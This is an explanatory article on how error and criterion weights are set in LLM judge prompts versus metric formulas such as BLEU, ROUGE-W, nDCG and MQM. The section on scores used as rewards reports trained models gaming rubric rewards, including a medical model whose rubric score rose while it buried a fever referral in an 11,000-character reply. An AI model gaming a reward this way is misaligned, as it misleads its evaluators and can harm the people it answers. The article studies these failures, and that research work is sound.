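# Error weights in LLM judge prompts compared with weights in metric formulas

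## How a score is built from criteria, weights and a combining rule

Automatic evaluation is the scoring of text by computer, without a person judging each item. Developers use it to compare translation systems, summarisers and chatbots, which produce far more text than people can grade. The older tool is the metric, a fixed formula that turns a text into a number. Many metrics measure how closely the text resembles a reference answer, which a person has written in advance. BLEU, a translation metric from 2002, counts how many short word sequences in a machine translation also occur in a human one, and lowers the score if the translation is too short. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) still ran it as a baseline in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. Such metrics are cheap and fast, but *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues,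 2026) points out that they often miss meaning and can break when an answer uses different wording.

The newer tool is the LLM judge. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, is given written instructions, called a prompt, and the text to evaluate. It returns a score or picks the better of two texts. It can also explain its verdict and suggest improvements (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*).

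Whether a score comes from a metric or an LLM judge, someone has to decide how much each kind of error counts. For example, they must decide how much worse a wrong dose in a medical answer is than a clumsy sentence. The designer of a metric sets these weights in the formula, while the user of an LLM judge can write them into the prompt. Xie, Gwizdz and Feng (2025) recommend putting them in the prompt in *Prompting a Weighting Mechanism into LLM-as-a-Judge in Two-Step*, arguing in part that weights in formulas limit scale and generality.

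### Detecting, weighing, combining

Any evaluation can be split into three steps: detecting what is right or wrong in the text, deciding how much each finding matters, and combining the findings into one score or choice.

A criterion is one quality or requirement, such as "gives the correct dose", and a rubric is a written set of criteria, sometimes with levels or weights. Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to grade essays. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric asks for a single overall judgement, an analytic one scores several qualities separately, and an atomic one uses only yes-or-no questions. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for rubric-based evaluation, also accepts levels on a scale and unordered categories, and assigns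 each option a number between 0 and 1.

In translation, evaluators usually mark errors rather than check requirements, and they label each error by severity. The yearly Conference on Machine Translation, WMT (2026), uses two levels. A minor error, such as awkward phrasing, leaves the core message intact, while a major error confuses or misrepresents the meaning. Some schemes add a critical level above these.

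A weight is a number that fixes how much a criterion or an error changes the final score. A severity such as "major" is only a label, so someone still has to decide how many points to deduct for a major error.

Aggregation is the step that turns several verdicts into one score. The most common rule is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_K v_K$$

Here $v_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it does not, and the weights $w_k$ are zero or more and add up to 1.

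In a traditional metric, people choose the formula once and code applies it from then on. Even a formula with no visible weights has them. BLEU, for example, gives equal weight to every matching word sequence of a given length, so a missing "not" can lower the score as little as a missing "the".

By contrast, an LLM judge that gives one overall score detects errors, weighs them and combines them in a single reply. Dev and colleagues tested this approach as "single rubric". One prompt holds the instruction, the question, the answer and a description of each possible score, and the model replies once. If the prompt says that factual errors matter more than style, that is prompt-level weighting, which the judge itself has to apply. The reply contains no list of weights, so anyone who wants to know how much a factual error lowered the score must estimate it from many verdicts.

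Hybrid methods split the scoring between a judge and a formula. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that research questions and write reports, has an LLM judge mark each criterion pass or fail, using criteria that human annotators have already weighted. A formula divides the weight of the criteria passed by the total weight for that task, then averages the results so that every task counts the same, however long its rubric. WMT does something similar for translation, following MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), which scores translations by the number and severity of their errors. The competing systems mark the errors and their severities, and code subtracts 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one from a starting score of 100, stopping at zero. A translation with one major and two minor errors therefore gets 85. Both methods use formula weighting, because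 code or arithmetic outside the judge applies the weights.

| | Who detects | Who decides importance | Who combines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional metric | Code, often by comparison with a reference answer | The designer, in the formula | Code |
| LLM judge, overall scoring | The judge | The prompt's author in words, if at all; the judge applies it | The judge |
| Hybrid | The judge, with separate verdicts | People or a fitting procedure, as numbers | Code |

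An algorithm can choose the weights in a hybrid instead of people. Dev and colleagues also tried a version in which one model broke a rubric into smaller criteria and an optimisation algorithm searched for the weights that gave the least error on a set of practice answers.

### The same verdicts under different weights

Suppose a rubric has three criteria: correctness, completeness and presentation. Answer A is correct but incomplete and plainly presented. Answer B is wrong but complete and very well presented.

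| | Correct | Complete | Polished | Score, equal weights | Score, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Answer B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The wrong answer scores higher with equal weights, but the right answer, A, scores higher when correctness has a weight of 0.6, even though the answers and verdicts are the same. A scores higher whenever correctness carries more than half of the total weight.

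Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) give a very similar example in *Not All Criteria Matter*. One answer names Paris as the capital of France. Another gets the capital wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing, and it scores higher when all the criteria have equal weight.

The effect of a weight also depends on the rest of the rubric. The weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 are in the ratio 3 to 1 to 1. Suppose the rubric's author adds two minor criteria, a heading and a friendly closing, each worth as much as polish, and only B meets them. A now has 3 points of 7 and B has 4, so the wrong answer scores higher again, even though correctness still counts three times as much as each other criterion. Overlapping criteria cause the same problem less visibly. In a second case from Yang and colleagues, about longer opening hours, an answer that explains both benefits and drawbacks loses to a less thorough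 one because three criteria all reward the same recommendation.

The combining rule affects the score independently of the weights. Under a veto rule, one fault fails an answer whatever its merits, so if a wrong answer triggers a veto, B gets zero under any weights.

A negative weight is milder than a veto because an answer can earn the lost points back on other criteria. The toolkit of Rao and Callison-Burch adds up the weights of the criteria met, subtracts the penalties, divides by the total of the positive weights, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Adding a criterion "states something false" with weight −0.5 to the 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 rubric lowers B's score to 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which the formula raises to 0. Because of this limit, a bad answer and a much worse one can both score 0.

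An LLM judge told that "correctness matters most" should also choose A, but no formula guarantees that it will, so its behaviour has to be tested experimentally.

### How researchers test a judge

The standard test is comparison with people. The guidance of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is that evaluators should validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. People label the sample, the judge scores the same items, and a statistic summarises how well they match. A few statistics recur:

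- Percent agreement is the share of items on which judge and human give the same verdict. Xie and colleagues use it under the name Human Alignment Rate.
- Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for luck: $\kappa = (P_o - P_e)/(1 - P_e)$, where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level.
- Rank correlation, for example Kendall's tau, measures whether the judge puts texts in the same order as people do, and runs from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order.
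- Pairwise accuracy is how often the judge prefers the same one of two texts, or of two systems, as people do.

A judge that prefers B to A, where people prefer A, has got one pair wrong.

A judge can look much more or less reliable depending on the statistic used to measure agreement. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, compared its judge with three legal experts and found an average agreement of 79.36 percent, but a kappa of only 0.589. Under the kappa formula, those two figures imply a chance agreement of about one half, so two raters would reach a good part of the 79 percent without looking at the answers. For a rough comparison, human raters in *Judge's Verdict* (2025) agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.801, on different material.

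*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) observes that Kendall's tau, a rank-based measure, treats a tiny preference like a large one, so it can penalize a judge for swapping two translations of nearly equal quality. Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, reflects the size of differences, but Lavie and colleagues warn that a few outliers can distort it.

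A judge's accuracy also depends on what it ranks, and a judge that is good enough to choose between systems can still be a poor guide to a single text. In the same competition, GPT-4.1 with a simple template prompt had a pairwise accuracy of 0.849 in telling which of two translation systems was better overall, compared with 0.767 for BLEU. On individual passages BLEU did better, scoring 0.543 against 0.489 for GPT-4.1 on a version of pairwise accuracy that gives credit for ties.

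Greater agreement among LLM judges does not necessarily mean greater agreement with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), five judges scored the same items under several versions of each rubric. Clarifying a rubric without human labels raised consensus among the judges but not their agreement with humans. Comparisons with human labels can also be flawed, as Chehbouni and colleagues found with SummEval, a widely used set of news summaries with human ratings. The original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries at once. Later studies tested LLM judges against those ratings but used other scales, other definitions of fluency, and in one case no definition. A low correlation in these studies could mean that the judge was bad or that it was given a different task from the annotators.

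High overall agreement doesn't prove that the weights are good. If most correct answers in a sample are also complete and well written, nearly any set of weights will rank them properly, and even a judge that mostly rewards polish will appear accurate. Only cases where the criteria conflict, such as A against B, show whether the weights are right. Rao and Callison-Burch built such conflicts into CHARM-100, a set of 100 chatbot conversations, to catch judges that rely on a general impression of quality. Some of the conversations are naturally written but factually wrong.

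### When the score becomes a reward

Developers also use judge scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. *EvoRubrics* (2026) uses the same normalised rubric score as an evaluation metric and as the training reward. So a wrong weight affects what a model learns as well as how finished answers are ranked. Training on the equal-weight rubric above rewards a model for producing more answers like B. Yang and colleagues found that weighting criteria by importance produced better models than weighting them equally.

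The balance between what a rubric rewards and what it penalizes may also matter. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 rubric items and found that most of the reward weight was on things an answer should contain, and much less was on things it should avoid. This may be because listing the facts an answer needs is easier than listing every way it could mislead. Training on these rubrics was correlated with longer answers and more incorrect claims.

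*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes a reward failure in a medical experiment to the combining rule rather than the weights. Training a small model on a weighted sum of criteria raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, about whether the answer made the right decision for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. (An LLM judge, not clinicians, scored both.) Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which asked that the referral to a doctor not be buried in text. Because the criteria were summed, points for easily added advice made up for the missed decision. When the researchers grouped the criteria without rewording them, and gave a group credit only if the answer met every criterion in it, the model recovered about a third of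 the loss.

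## Weights inside metric formulas

In BLEU, the weights are a side effect of how the formula counts. Many other metrics have an explicit setting for importance, which a designer can change without altering the rest of the formula.

### F-beta, ROUGE-W and nDCG

The F-beta score suits tasks where a system picks items out of a larger set, such as a program that flags errors in a text. Precision, $P$, is the share of flagged items that really are errors. Recall, $R$, is the share of all the errors that the program flagged. The score combines the two:

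$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Suppose a text contains 10 errors and the program flags 5 passages, 4 of them correctly. Precision is then 0.8 and recall 0.4. With $\beta = 1$ the two count equally and the score is 0.53. With $\beta = 0.5$, which favours precision, the score rises to 0.67, and with $\beta = 2$, which favours recall, it falls to 0.44.

The weight is easier to see when the formula uses counts instead of shares:

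$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP + \beta^2\,FN + FP}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of correct flags (4), $FN$ the number of missed errors (6) and $FP$ the number of false alarms (1). A missed error counts $\beta^2$ times as much as a false alarm. At $\beta = 0.5$, four misses weigh as much as one false alarm, and at $\beta = 2$, one miss weighs as much as four false alarms.

Lin (2004) presented ROUGE, a family of metrics that compare a summary with one that a person wrote. One of them, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. In one of Lin's examples, where letters stand for words, the reference is A B C D E F G, and two of the candidates are A B C D H I K and A H B K C I D. ROUGE-L gives each of these candidates 4/7 because both contain A, B, C and D in order, although only the first has them together.

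ROUGE-W separates the two by giving an unbroken run of $k$ matching words $f(k)$ points, where $f$ grows faster than $k$. With $f(k) = k^2$, the unbroken run gets 16 points and the four scattered matches get 1 each, for a total of 4. Dividing each total by 49, the score for a perfect match, and taking the square root returns the scores to the original scale, which gives $\sqrt{16/49} = 0.57$ for the unbroken run and $\sqrt{4/49} = 0.29$ for the scattered matches. The exponent sets the weight, and with an exponent of 1 the two candidates tie again.

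For ranked lists, such as search results, a common metric is nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). It divides the relevance grade of each result by a number that grows with the result's position $i$, and compares the total with that of the best possible order:

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_i \frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{nDCG} = \frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the best order}}$$

DCG divides a result's grade by 1 in first place, 1.58 in second and 2 in third, so a result in third place counts half as much as it would in first. If a list of two results ranks the one with grade 1 above the one with grade 3, its DCG is 1 + 3/1.58 = 2.89. The best order would give 3.63, so nDCG is 0.80. A widely used variant replaces each grade, $rel$, with $2^{rel} - 1$. This raises the ratio between the two grades from 3:1 to 7:1 and lowers the list's nDCG to 0.71.

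These three formulas weigh misses against false alarms, unbroken runs against scattered matches, and high positions against low ones. None of them measures how badly a mistake distorts the meaning of a text, because that requires reading the text.

### How MQM turns marked errors into a score

MQM leaves the reading to people and the scoring to arithmetic. An annotator highlights each faulty stretch of a translation and gives it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, give the general form of the formula, in which $n_{ij}$ is the number of errors of type $i$ and severity $j$:

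$$\text{penalty} = \sum_{i,j} n_{ij} \times s_j \times t_i$$

There are two sets of weights, one for severity ($s_j$) and one for error type ($t_i$). By default every type has a weight of 1, so an error's weight depends only on its severity. A client who orders legal translations might raise the weight of accuracy errors, and one who orders advertising might raise the weight of style errors.

The numbers that most translation researchers use come from Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. Professional translators annotated 1,418 English–German and 2,000 Chinese–English segments, each in ten versions, some by machines and some by people. (A segment is one or more sentences.) Three translators rated each version, and the study scored their labels with these weights:

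| Severity | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Non-translation | 25 |
| Major | Everything else | 5 |
| Minor | Punctuation | 0.1 |
| Minor | Everything else | 1 |
| Neutral | Everything | 0 |

The label "non-translation" applies to a whole segment that is too garbled to pick out individual errors. Its weight of 25 equals that of five major errors, which is the worst score a segment can get because annotators marked at most five errors per segment. A segment with eight major errors therefore scores the same as one with five.

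Minor punctuation errors, such as the wrong style of quotation mark, get a weight of 0.1 because they don't change the meaning and software can easily correct them. Freitag and colleagues wanted such errors to affect the ranking only of systems that are otherwise equal. A missing comma that changes the meaning, as in "Let's eat grandma", counts as a major error and gets a weight of 5.

These choices have a large effect. In the English–German data, punctuation made up 20 percent of all marked errors but less than 2 percent of the machine translations' penalty points. Mistranslations made up a third of the errors and over half of the points. Non-translations were only 0.2 percent of the errors, but they added about twice as many penalty points to the machine translations as punctuation did.

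To set the major weight, Freitag and colleagues fixed the minor weight at 1 and tried major weights from 1 up to 10, which the MQM standard then recommended. For each weight, they repeatedly resampled the data and checked whether the ranking of the systems stayed the same. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart. Some trade-off is expected, because a high weight lets a few major errors decide the ranking, so that a different sample of segments can reverse it, while a low weight makes major errors count for hardly more than minor ones.

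The weight of 5 comes from a test of statistical stability, not from asking readers how many awkward phrases they would accept in exchange for one wrong fact. Their answer might well be different for a novel and a medicine leaflet.

Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical level because whether an error is critical often depends on whether it does unusual harm in a particular application. For general translation, they expected annotators to disagree about the line between major and critical errors, while the line between true errors and imperfections seemed easier to draw. Dropping the level probably makes the labels more consistent, but a dangerous error in a safety warning now gets the same 5-point penalty as an ordinary mistranslation.

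The exact weight may matter less for ranking whole systems than all this suggests. Freitag and colleagues found that major errors alone produced almost the same order as the full score, with exceptions only where systems scored close together. In the English–German data, eTranslation ranked ahead of Tencent's system on the full score, with 2.33 penalty points per segment against 2.35, but behind it on major errors alone.

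Qian, Orăsan and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation*, ran a similar stability test on translated Chinese social media posts annotated for errors in preserving emotion. They compared four sets of weights by drawing pairs of random samples, ranking the scores and correlating the rankings. Weights of 1, 5 and 10 for minor, major and critical errors gave a correlation of 0.27, compared with about 0.05 for the other three sets. They adopted the 1, 5 and 10 weights, but 0.27 is a weak correlation, so the test only weakly supports them.

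### Which variants are in use

A ratio of 5 to 1 between major and minor errors is common but not universal. The European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation grades its contractors' work with multipliers of 50, 150 and 1,500 for minor, major and critical errors, according to its *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024). A major error there counts three times as much as a minor one. At WMT in 2026, the deductions are 10 points for a major error and 2.5 for a minor one, a ratio of 4 to 1.

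Schemes differ more over critical errors. The older MQM standard recommended weights of 1, 10 and 100 for the three levels. Lommel and colleagues describe a default of 1, 5 and 25, and argue for steep steps because the risk from an error rises steeply with its severity. *LQM* (Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three values for translations to and from Arabic dialects. *REBEAL* (2026), a study of errors in human reference translations, instead follows Freitag's weights and scores any critical error in the older WMT data as major, which gives it 5 points rather than 25.

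Formulas also differ in how they treat text length. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) notes that WMT's 2023 campaign added up the points in each segment. The current MQM standard instead divides the total by the number of words. This difference can reverse a comparison. A 40-word segment with two minor errors has 2 points and a 10-word segment with one minor error has 1, so the short segment looks better. Per 100 words, however, the long segment has 5 points and the short one has 10.

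The unit varies too. *Text-Only vs. Image-Aware VLM Judges for Manga Translation Evaluation* (2026), a study of comic translation, reports penalty points per 100 words of the translation, while Transius, at the University of Geneva, counts them per 1,000 words of the source text. Magdy and colleagues turn the penalty into a score out of 100:

$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\; 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{penalty}}{\text{number of words}}\right)\right)$$

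With a critical weight of 25, one critical error reduces the score of any sentence of 25 words or fewer to zero, and one major error does the same for sentences of up to five words. In short sentences, these errors therefore act as a veto, even though the formula has no explicit veto rule.

The European Parliament's scheme has the same property. It starts from a top mark of 100 and subtracts 100 times the penalty divided by the number of characters, treating any sample shorter than 1,500 characters as if it had 1,500. In a sample of that size, with an error-type weight of 1, a minor error removes 3.3 points, a major error 10, and a critical error all 100. In a sample ten times as long, the critical error removes only 10 points. Lommel and colleagues report that in many systems, by contrast, a single critical error fails the text automatically.

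| Scheme | Minor | Major | Critical | Length adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitag and colleagues | 1 (punctuation 0.1) | 5 | Not used | None |
| Lommel and colleagues, default | 1 | 5 | 25 | Per word |
| Directorate-General for Translation, rescaled | 1 | 3 | 30 | Per character |
| Qian and colleagues | 1 | 5 | 10 | None |
| *REBEAL* | 1 (punctuation 0.1) | 5 | 5 | None |
| Magdy and colleagues | 1 | 5 | 25 | Per word |

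A user also has to set a limit on penalty points. In an example from Lommel and colleagues, a legal client accepts 5 points per 1,000 words and a technical help forum accepts 28. They rescale the points so that the limit always falls on the same pass mark and people don't have to remember a different limit for each kind of text. If the limit is 20 points and the pass mark is 85, each point lowers the score by 15/20 = 0.75, and a text with 15.6 points gets 100 − 11.7 = 88.3. The rescaling makes scores easier to read but doesn't change how texts of the same kind rank.

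Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* that two or three severity levels are too few, because many errors are clearly worse than minor without being major. Their annotators grade each error from 1 to 5, and the score is the sum of the grades. To compare with older results, they also convert grades 4 and 5 to major and grades 2 and 3 to minor, then apply the usual weights of 5 and 1.

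The conversion can change which translation ranks higher. On the fine scale, a translation with one grade 4 error loses 4 points and a translation with two grade 3 errors loses 6, so the first ranks higher. After conversion, the first loses 5 points and the second loses 2, so the second ranks higher. WMT has a similar division. Its guidelines describe four degrees of severity, and *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) follows them in treating degrees 1 and 2 as minor and 3 and 4 as major. An annotator's choice between degrees 2 and 3 therefore determines whether the minor or major deduction applies, while a choice between 3 and 4 does not affect the score.

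### When a new weight reverses a ranking

Suppose two translations of the same two-segment passage have the following errors. A lower penalty is better.

| | Errors | Penalty, major weight 5 | Penalty, major weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation X | 1 major, 2 minor, 1 minor punctuation slip | 5 + 2 + 0.1 = 7.1 | 3 + 2 + 0.1 = 5.1 |
| Translation Y | 6 minor | 6 | 6 |

Y is better with Freitag's weights, but X is better with a major weight of 3, the European Parliament's ratio, even though the annotators' labels are the same. The order flips at a major weight of 3.9, where $w + 2.1 = 6$. At WMT's ratio of 4 to 1, Y is still better, by 0.1 points.

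Whether X or Y should win depends on what readers need. Y may be tiring to read but gets the message across, while X reads well apart from one place where it may mislead. Someone who chooses a weight of 3.9 regards the two as equally bad. Asking a client whether they agree is more concrete than asking "how important is accuracy?"

Giving every error the same weight can also mislead. Ding (2026), in *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, compares five machine interpreting systems with 26 human interpreters and warns against relying on raw error counts. Ding cites an English–Greek study in which a human interpreter made 49 errors and an AI system made 28. Most of the interpreter's errors were omissions, and the rates of major errors were much closer, at 1.9 per 1,000 words for the interpreter and 1.4 for the AI system.

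### What a formula guarantees

A formula always gives the same score to two texts with the same length and the same list of errors. Anyone can read the weights and object to them. Because the score is a sum, anyone can also calculate in advance how a different weight would change it, as with the 3.9 above.

Testing other weights takes almost no computation once the labels exist. *TermJudge* (2026), a metric for technical terms in translation, has a language model label each doubtful term and uses a fixed table to turn the labels into penalties. Its developers re-scored the saved labels under 4,096 combinations of weights without calling the model again. Raising the weight of grammar errors around a term from 1 to 4 lowered the average agreement with human rankings of systems from 0.833 to 0.774, while changing the weight for misread term structure had no measurable effect. The developers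 suggest that the higher grammar weight mostly added noise because the model was unreliable at spotting those errors.

The guarantee covers only the step from labels to score. Popov and colleagues had professional linguists re-annotate English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 competition, then computed weighted sums of major and minor errors from both sets of labels. The linguists spent over six minutes on each segment, compared with a median of 34 seconds for the original annotators, and found about seven times as many errors. The human translation ranked first with the original labels but third, behind two machine systems, with the linguists' labels. In this case, changing the annotators affected the result more than a modest change of weights usually would.

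Lommel and colleagues go further, arguing that scores for single sentences make no sense, whatever method produces them, because trained linguists disagree too much about individual errors. They consider ordinary MQM scoring suitable for samples of roughly 300 words or more. On that view, the difference between 7.1 and 6 in the example is calculated correctly, but from labels that another annotator might not have given.

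### Context and unlisted errors

A formula multiplies a label by a number, so it accounts for context only if the label already does. Omitting the comma in "Let's eat, grandma" loses 5 points instead of 0.1 because a person noticed that the omission changes the meaning. Similarly, interpreters often leave out a phrase on purpose to keep up with a speaker, and a count of missing information would penalise a sensible cut as much as a harmful one. Before applying the weights, Ding therefore had expert raters judge whether the key message would still reach a listener.

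Adding up the points also assumes that each error does harm independently of the others. Lommel and colleagues note that some errors occur only because of others, and that readers grow more sensitive as errors accumulate. One large buyer of translations told them that one major mistranslation was enough to fail a one-page sample, and that three or four were enough to fail a seven-page sample. The buyer considered seven far too many, but a formula that divides by length treats seven errors in seven pages the same as one error in one page. Lommel and colleagues therefore propose a curve that allows fewer errors per page in longer samples, though someone still has to set the curve in advance.

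Errors that the designers did not foresee are harder to handle. The core MQM list has 36 subcategories and the full one around 200, yet Popov and colleagues point out that MQM has no entry for tautology, a common fault in Russian and French. When Magdy and colleagues applied MQM to Arabic dialects, 60 percent of the 6,113 marked errors were labelled "mistranslation". Annotators used this label for anything that fitted nowhere else, including translations into the wrong dialect and mishandled proverbs.

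If every error type has the same weight, a wrong category doesn't affect the score, because severity alone sets the penalty. But a client who cares especially about dialect cannot give dialect errors a higher weight while they share a label with wrong words. Magdy and colleagues first had to write a new list of error types. Under that list, replies in standard Arabic where a dialect was needed made up 15 percent of all errors, and replies in the wrong dialect made up another 9 percent. Metrics that compare texts by code alone are even less adaptable. ROUGE-W can lower the score of a summary in the wrong dialect because it uses different words, but it has no separate weight for dialect errors.

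### Fitting weights to human ratings

Designers can also estimate weights from data instead of choosing them. If people have given each text an overall rating $y$, and annotators have counted the errors $x_k$ of each kind, a standard regression finds the weights that bring the formula closest to the ratings:

$$\min_{w} \sum_{\text{texts}} \Big( y - w_0 - \sum_k w_k x_k \Big)^2$$

The constant $w_0$ is the predicted rating of an error-free text. The fitted weights are still a list of numbers that anyone can inspect, and the same approach works for the criteria of a rubric. However, the weights depend on the sample. If critical errors are rare, a handful of texts determines their weight. If two kinds of error nearly always occur together, the regression cannot reliably separate their effects on the ratings.

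Learned metrics take this much further. Their developers train a neural network on human ratings, which spreads importance over a very large number of internal parameters. *The Devil is in the Errors* (Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023) reports that all the top entries in WMT's 2022 metrics competition were learned metrics. These metrics agree well with human ratings but usually return a single number that nobody can trace to particular errors. Fernandes and colleagues instead had a language model mark the errors, then calculated the score with MQM's arithmetic.

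Metrics trained on ratings can still depend on hand-picked weights. Fernandes and colleagues observe that most metrics that learn from MQM data use only the final scores and discard the marked errors. When those scores come from Freitag's formula, the 5-to-1 ratio is built into the network's training targets.

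## Weights written as instructions in a judge prompt

The weights in a formula are numbers, whether a person picks them or a regression fits them. A judge prompt can instead express weights in sentences and leave part of the decision to the judge. Most such instructions take one of six forms, shown here with invented prompt lines. The last column compares each form with a plain weighted sum.

| Form | Example | Can a plain weighted sum reproduce it? |
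|---|---|---|
| Named tiers | "Correctness is essential, completeness is important, presentation is optional." | Yes, once someone turns the names into numbers |
| Percentages | "Correctness counts for 60 percent, completeness for 20 and presentation for 20." | Yes |
| Deductions | "Start at 100. Subtract 10 for each false statement and 2 for each clumsy sentence." | Yes, apart from the floor at zero |
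| Tolerance clause | "Do not penalise missing trivia." | Yes, with a weight of 0, if someone lists the trivia first |
| Veto rule | "If the dose is wrong, give 0 whatever else the answer contains." | No, it needs an extra rule |
| Priorities by question type | "For a calculation, put the result first. For a letter of condolence, put tone first." | Only with separate weights for each type and a step that identifies the type |

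### Tiers, percentages and deductions

Named tiers rank criteria but don't specify how much more one tier counts than another. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a method for training models on rubric scores, language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question and gave each one a number and a label: Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The experiments used the labels, which were easier to apply and interpret.

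*MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, assigns each tier of criteria a number from −3 to +3. A criterion gets +3 if a response without it is "fundamentally flawed or incomplete", and +1 if it is a nice-to-have detail. The numbers don't quite match the definitions. In a plain sum, a response with four nice-to-have details but not the critical element gets 4 points, while a response with only the critical element gets 3. Someone who read only the definitions would probably rank the second response higher.

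A weighted sum can enforce strict tiers, in which no number of optional points makes up for a missing important one, but the weights then depend on the number of criteria in the rubric. If a rubric has one essential criterion, three important ones and four optional ones, and each optional criterion is worth 1, then each important one must be worth at least 5 and the essential one at least 3 × 5 + 4 + 1 = 20. Adding two optional criteria raises those minimums to 7 and 28. The instruction "correctness comes before everything else" needs no such adjustment, which makes weighting in the prompt more convenient, provided the judge applies the instruction as written.

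Percentage weights can be turned directly into a weighted sum if each criterion has its own score. A judge that returns only an overall score may never produce those separate scores, which leaves nothing definite to multiply by the 60 percent. For chat questions, the prompt for *RM-R1* (2025), a model trained to reason before it chooses between answers, has the judge write its own rubric, assign a weight to each item and justify its choices. The weights can therefore differ for every question, unlike those in a fixed formula, but they reflect the judge's priorities rather than anyone else's.

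Per-error deductions let small faults add up without the limit that a percentage weight sets. If presentation counts for 20 percent, even the worst-written answer loses only 20 points for it. At 2 points per clumsy sentence, an answer with 15 of them loses 30 points, as much as it would for three false statements at 10 points each. A prompt author who wants style to stay secondary has to add a limit, such as "subtract at most 10 points for style". A formula that deducts points per error would need the same cap.

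### Tolerance and question type

Some tolerance clauses set a weight to zero, while others change what counts as meeting a criterion. *LifeSearch* uses the second kind. Before a formula applies any weights, its judge accepts different wording with the same meaning, and approximate numbers where the criterion permits them. A clause that tolerates a limited number of errors needs a threshold in the formula. For example, "Ignore up to two typos" becomes max(0, *n* − 2), where *n* is the number of typos.

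The instruction "Do not penalise missing trivia" is harder to put into code, because whether a detail is trivial depends on the question. For example, a release date is trivia when someone asks how a feature works, but it is the answer if they ask when the feature came out.

Priorities that depend on question type raise the same difficulty. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) evaluates AI systems that operate graphical user interfaces (GUIs). A router model first predicts which of eight categories a task belongs to, such as deleting files or sending messages, and the judge then gets the rubric for that category. If the router picks the wrong category, the judge applies the wrong priorities even when it follows the rubric faithfully. In RM-R1, the judge does the sorting itself, first labeling each question as reasoning or chat.

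All six forms depend on the judge following its instructions. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), for instance, naming six important qualities in the prompt raised a small judge's accuracy by 3.0 points, while reweighting its separate verdicts on the same qualities raised it by 4.8.

### Veto rules

A weighted sum can partly imitate a veto. Suppose a rubric has two veto criteria, each with a weight of 1.1, and ordinary criteria whose weights add up to 1. An answer that meets both veto criteria and nothing else scores 2.2/3.2 = 0.69. An answer that fails one veto criterion and meets everything else scores 2.1/3.2 = 0.66. Every acceptable answer therefore ranks above every unacceptable one, which is enough for choosing the better of two. But the unacceptable answer still gets 0.66 instead of 0, which matters when someone averages the scores or trains a model on them. The acceptable answers are also limited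 to scores between 0.69 and 1.

Multiplication gives a true veto. *CARE* (2026), another training method, multiplies the rubric score by the verdicts on a set of hard constraints:

$$\text{score} = \Big(\sum_k w_k v_k\Big) \times \prod_j h_j$$

Here $h_j$ is 1 if the answer respects constraint $j$ and 0 if it does not, so one violation makes the whole score zero. The constraints are meant to ensure that a model gains nothing by gaming the rubric.

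A milder rule sets a minimum for the qualities that matter most. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) describes one for scoring the steps of a model's reasoning on seven qualities. The score is the weighted sum if logic and factuality both reach 0.5, and otherwise the lower of those two. A step with 0.4 for logic and 1 for everything else gets 0.4, whereas the weighted sum would give it at least 0.88.

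As written, that rule can also reward worse reasoning. Suppose a step scores 0.49 for logic, 1 for factuality and 0 for the other five qualities. Its logic is below the minimum, so the step scores 0.49. If its logic improves to 0.5, the weighted sum applies instead and the score drops to 0.30 or less, because no weight exceeds 0.2. Giving steps below the minimum the smaller of their current score and the weighted sum would fix this. When the researchers trained models with the rule, it had no effect, and they moved the check to the final choice between answers.

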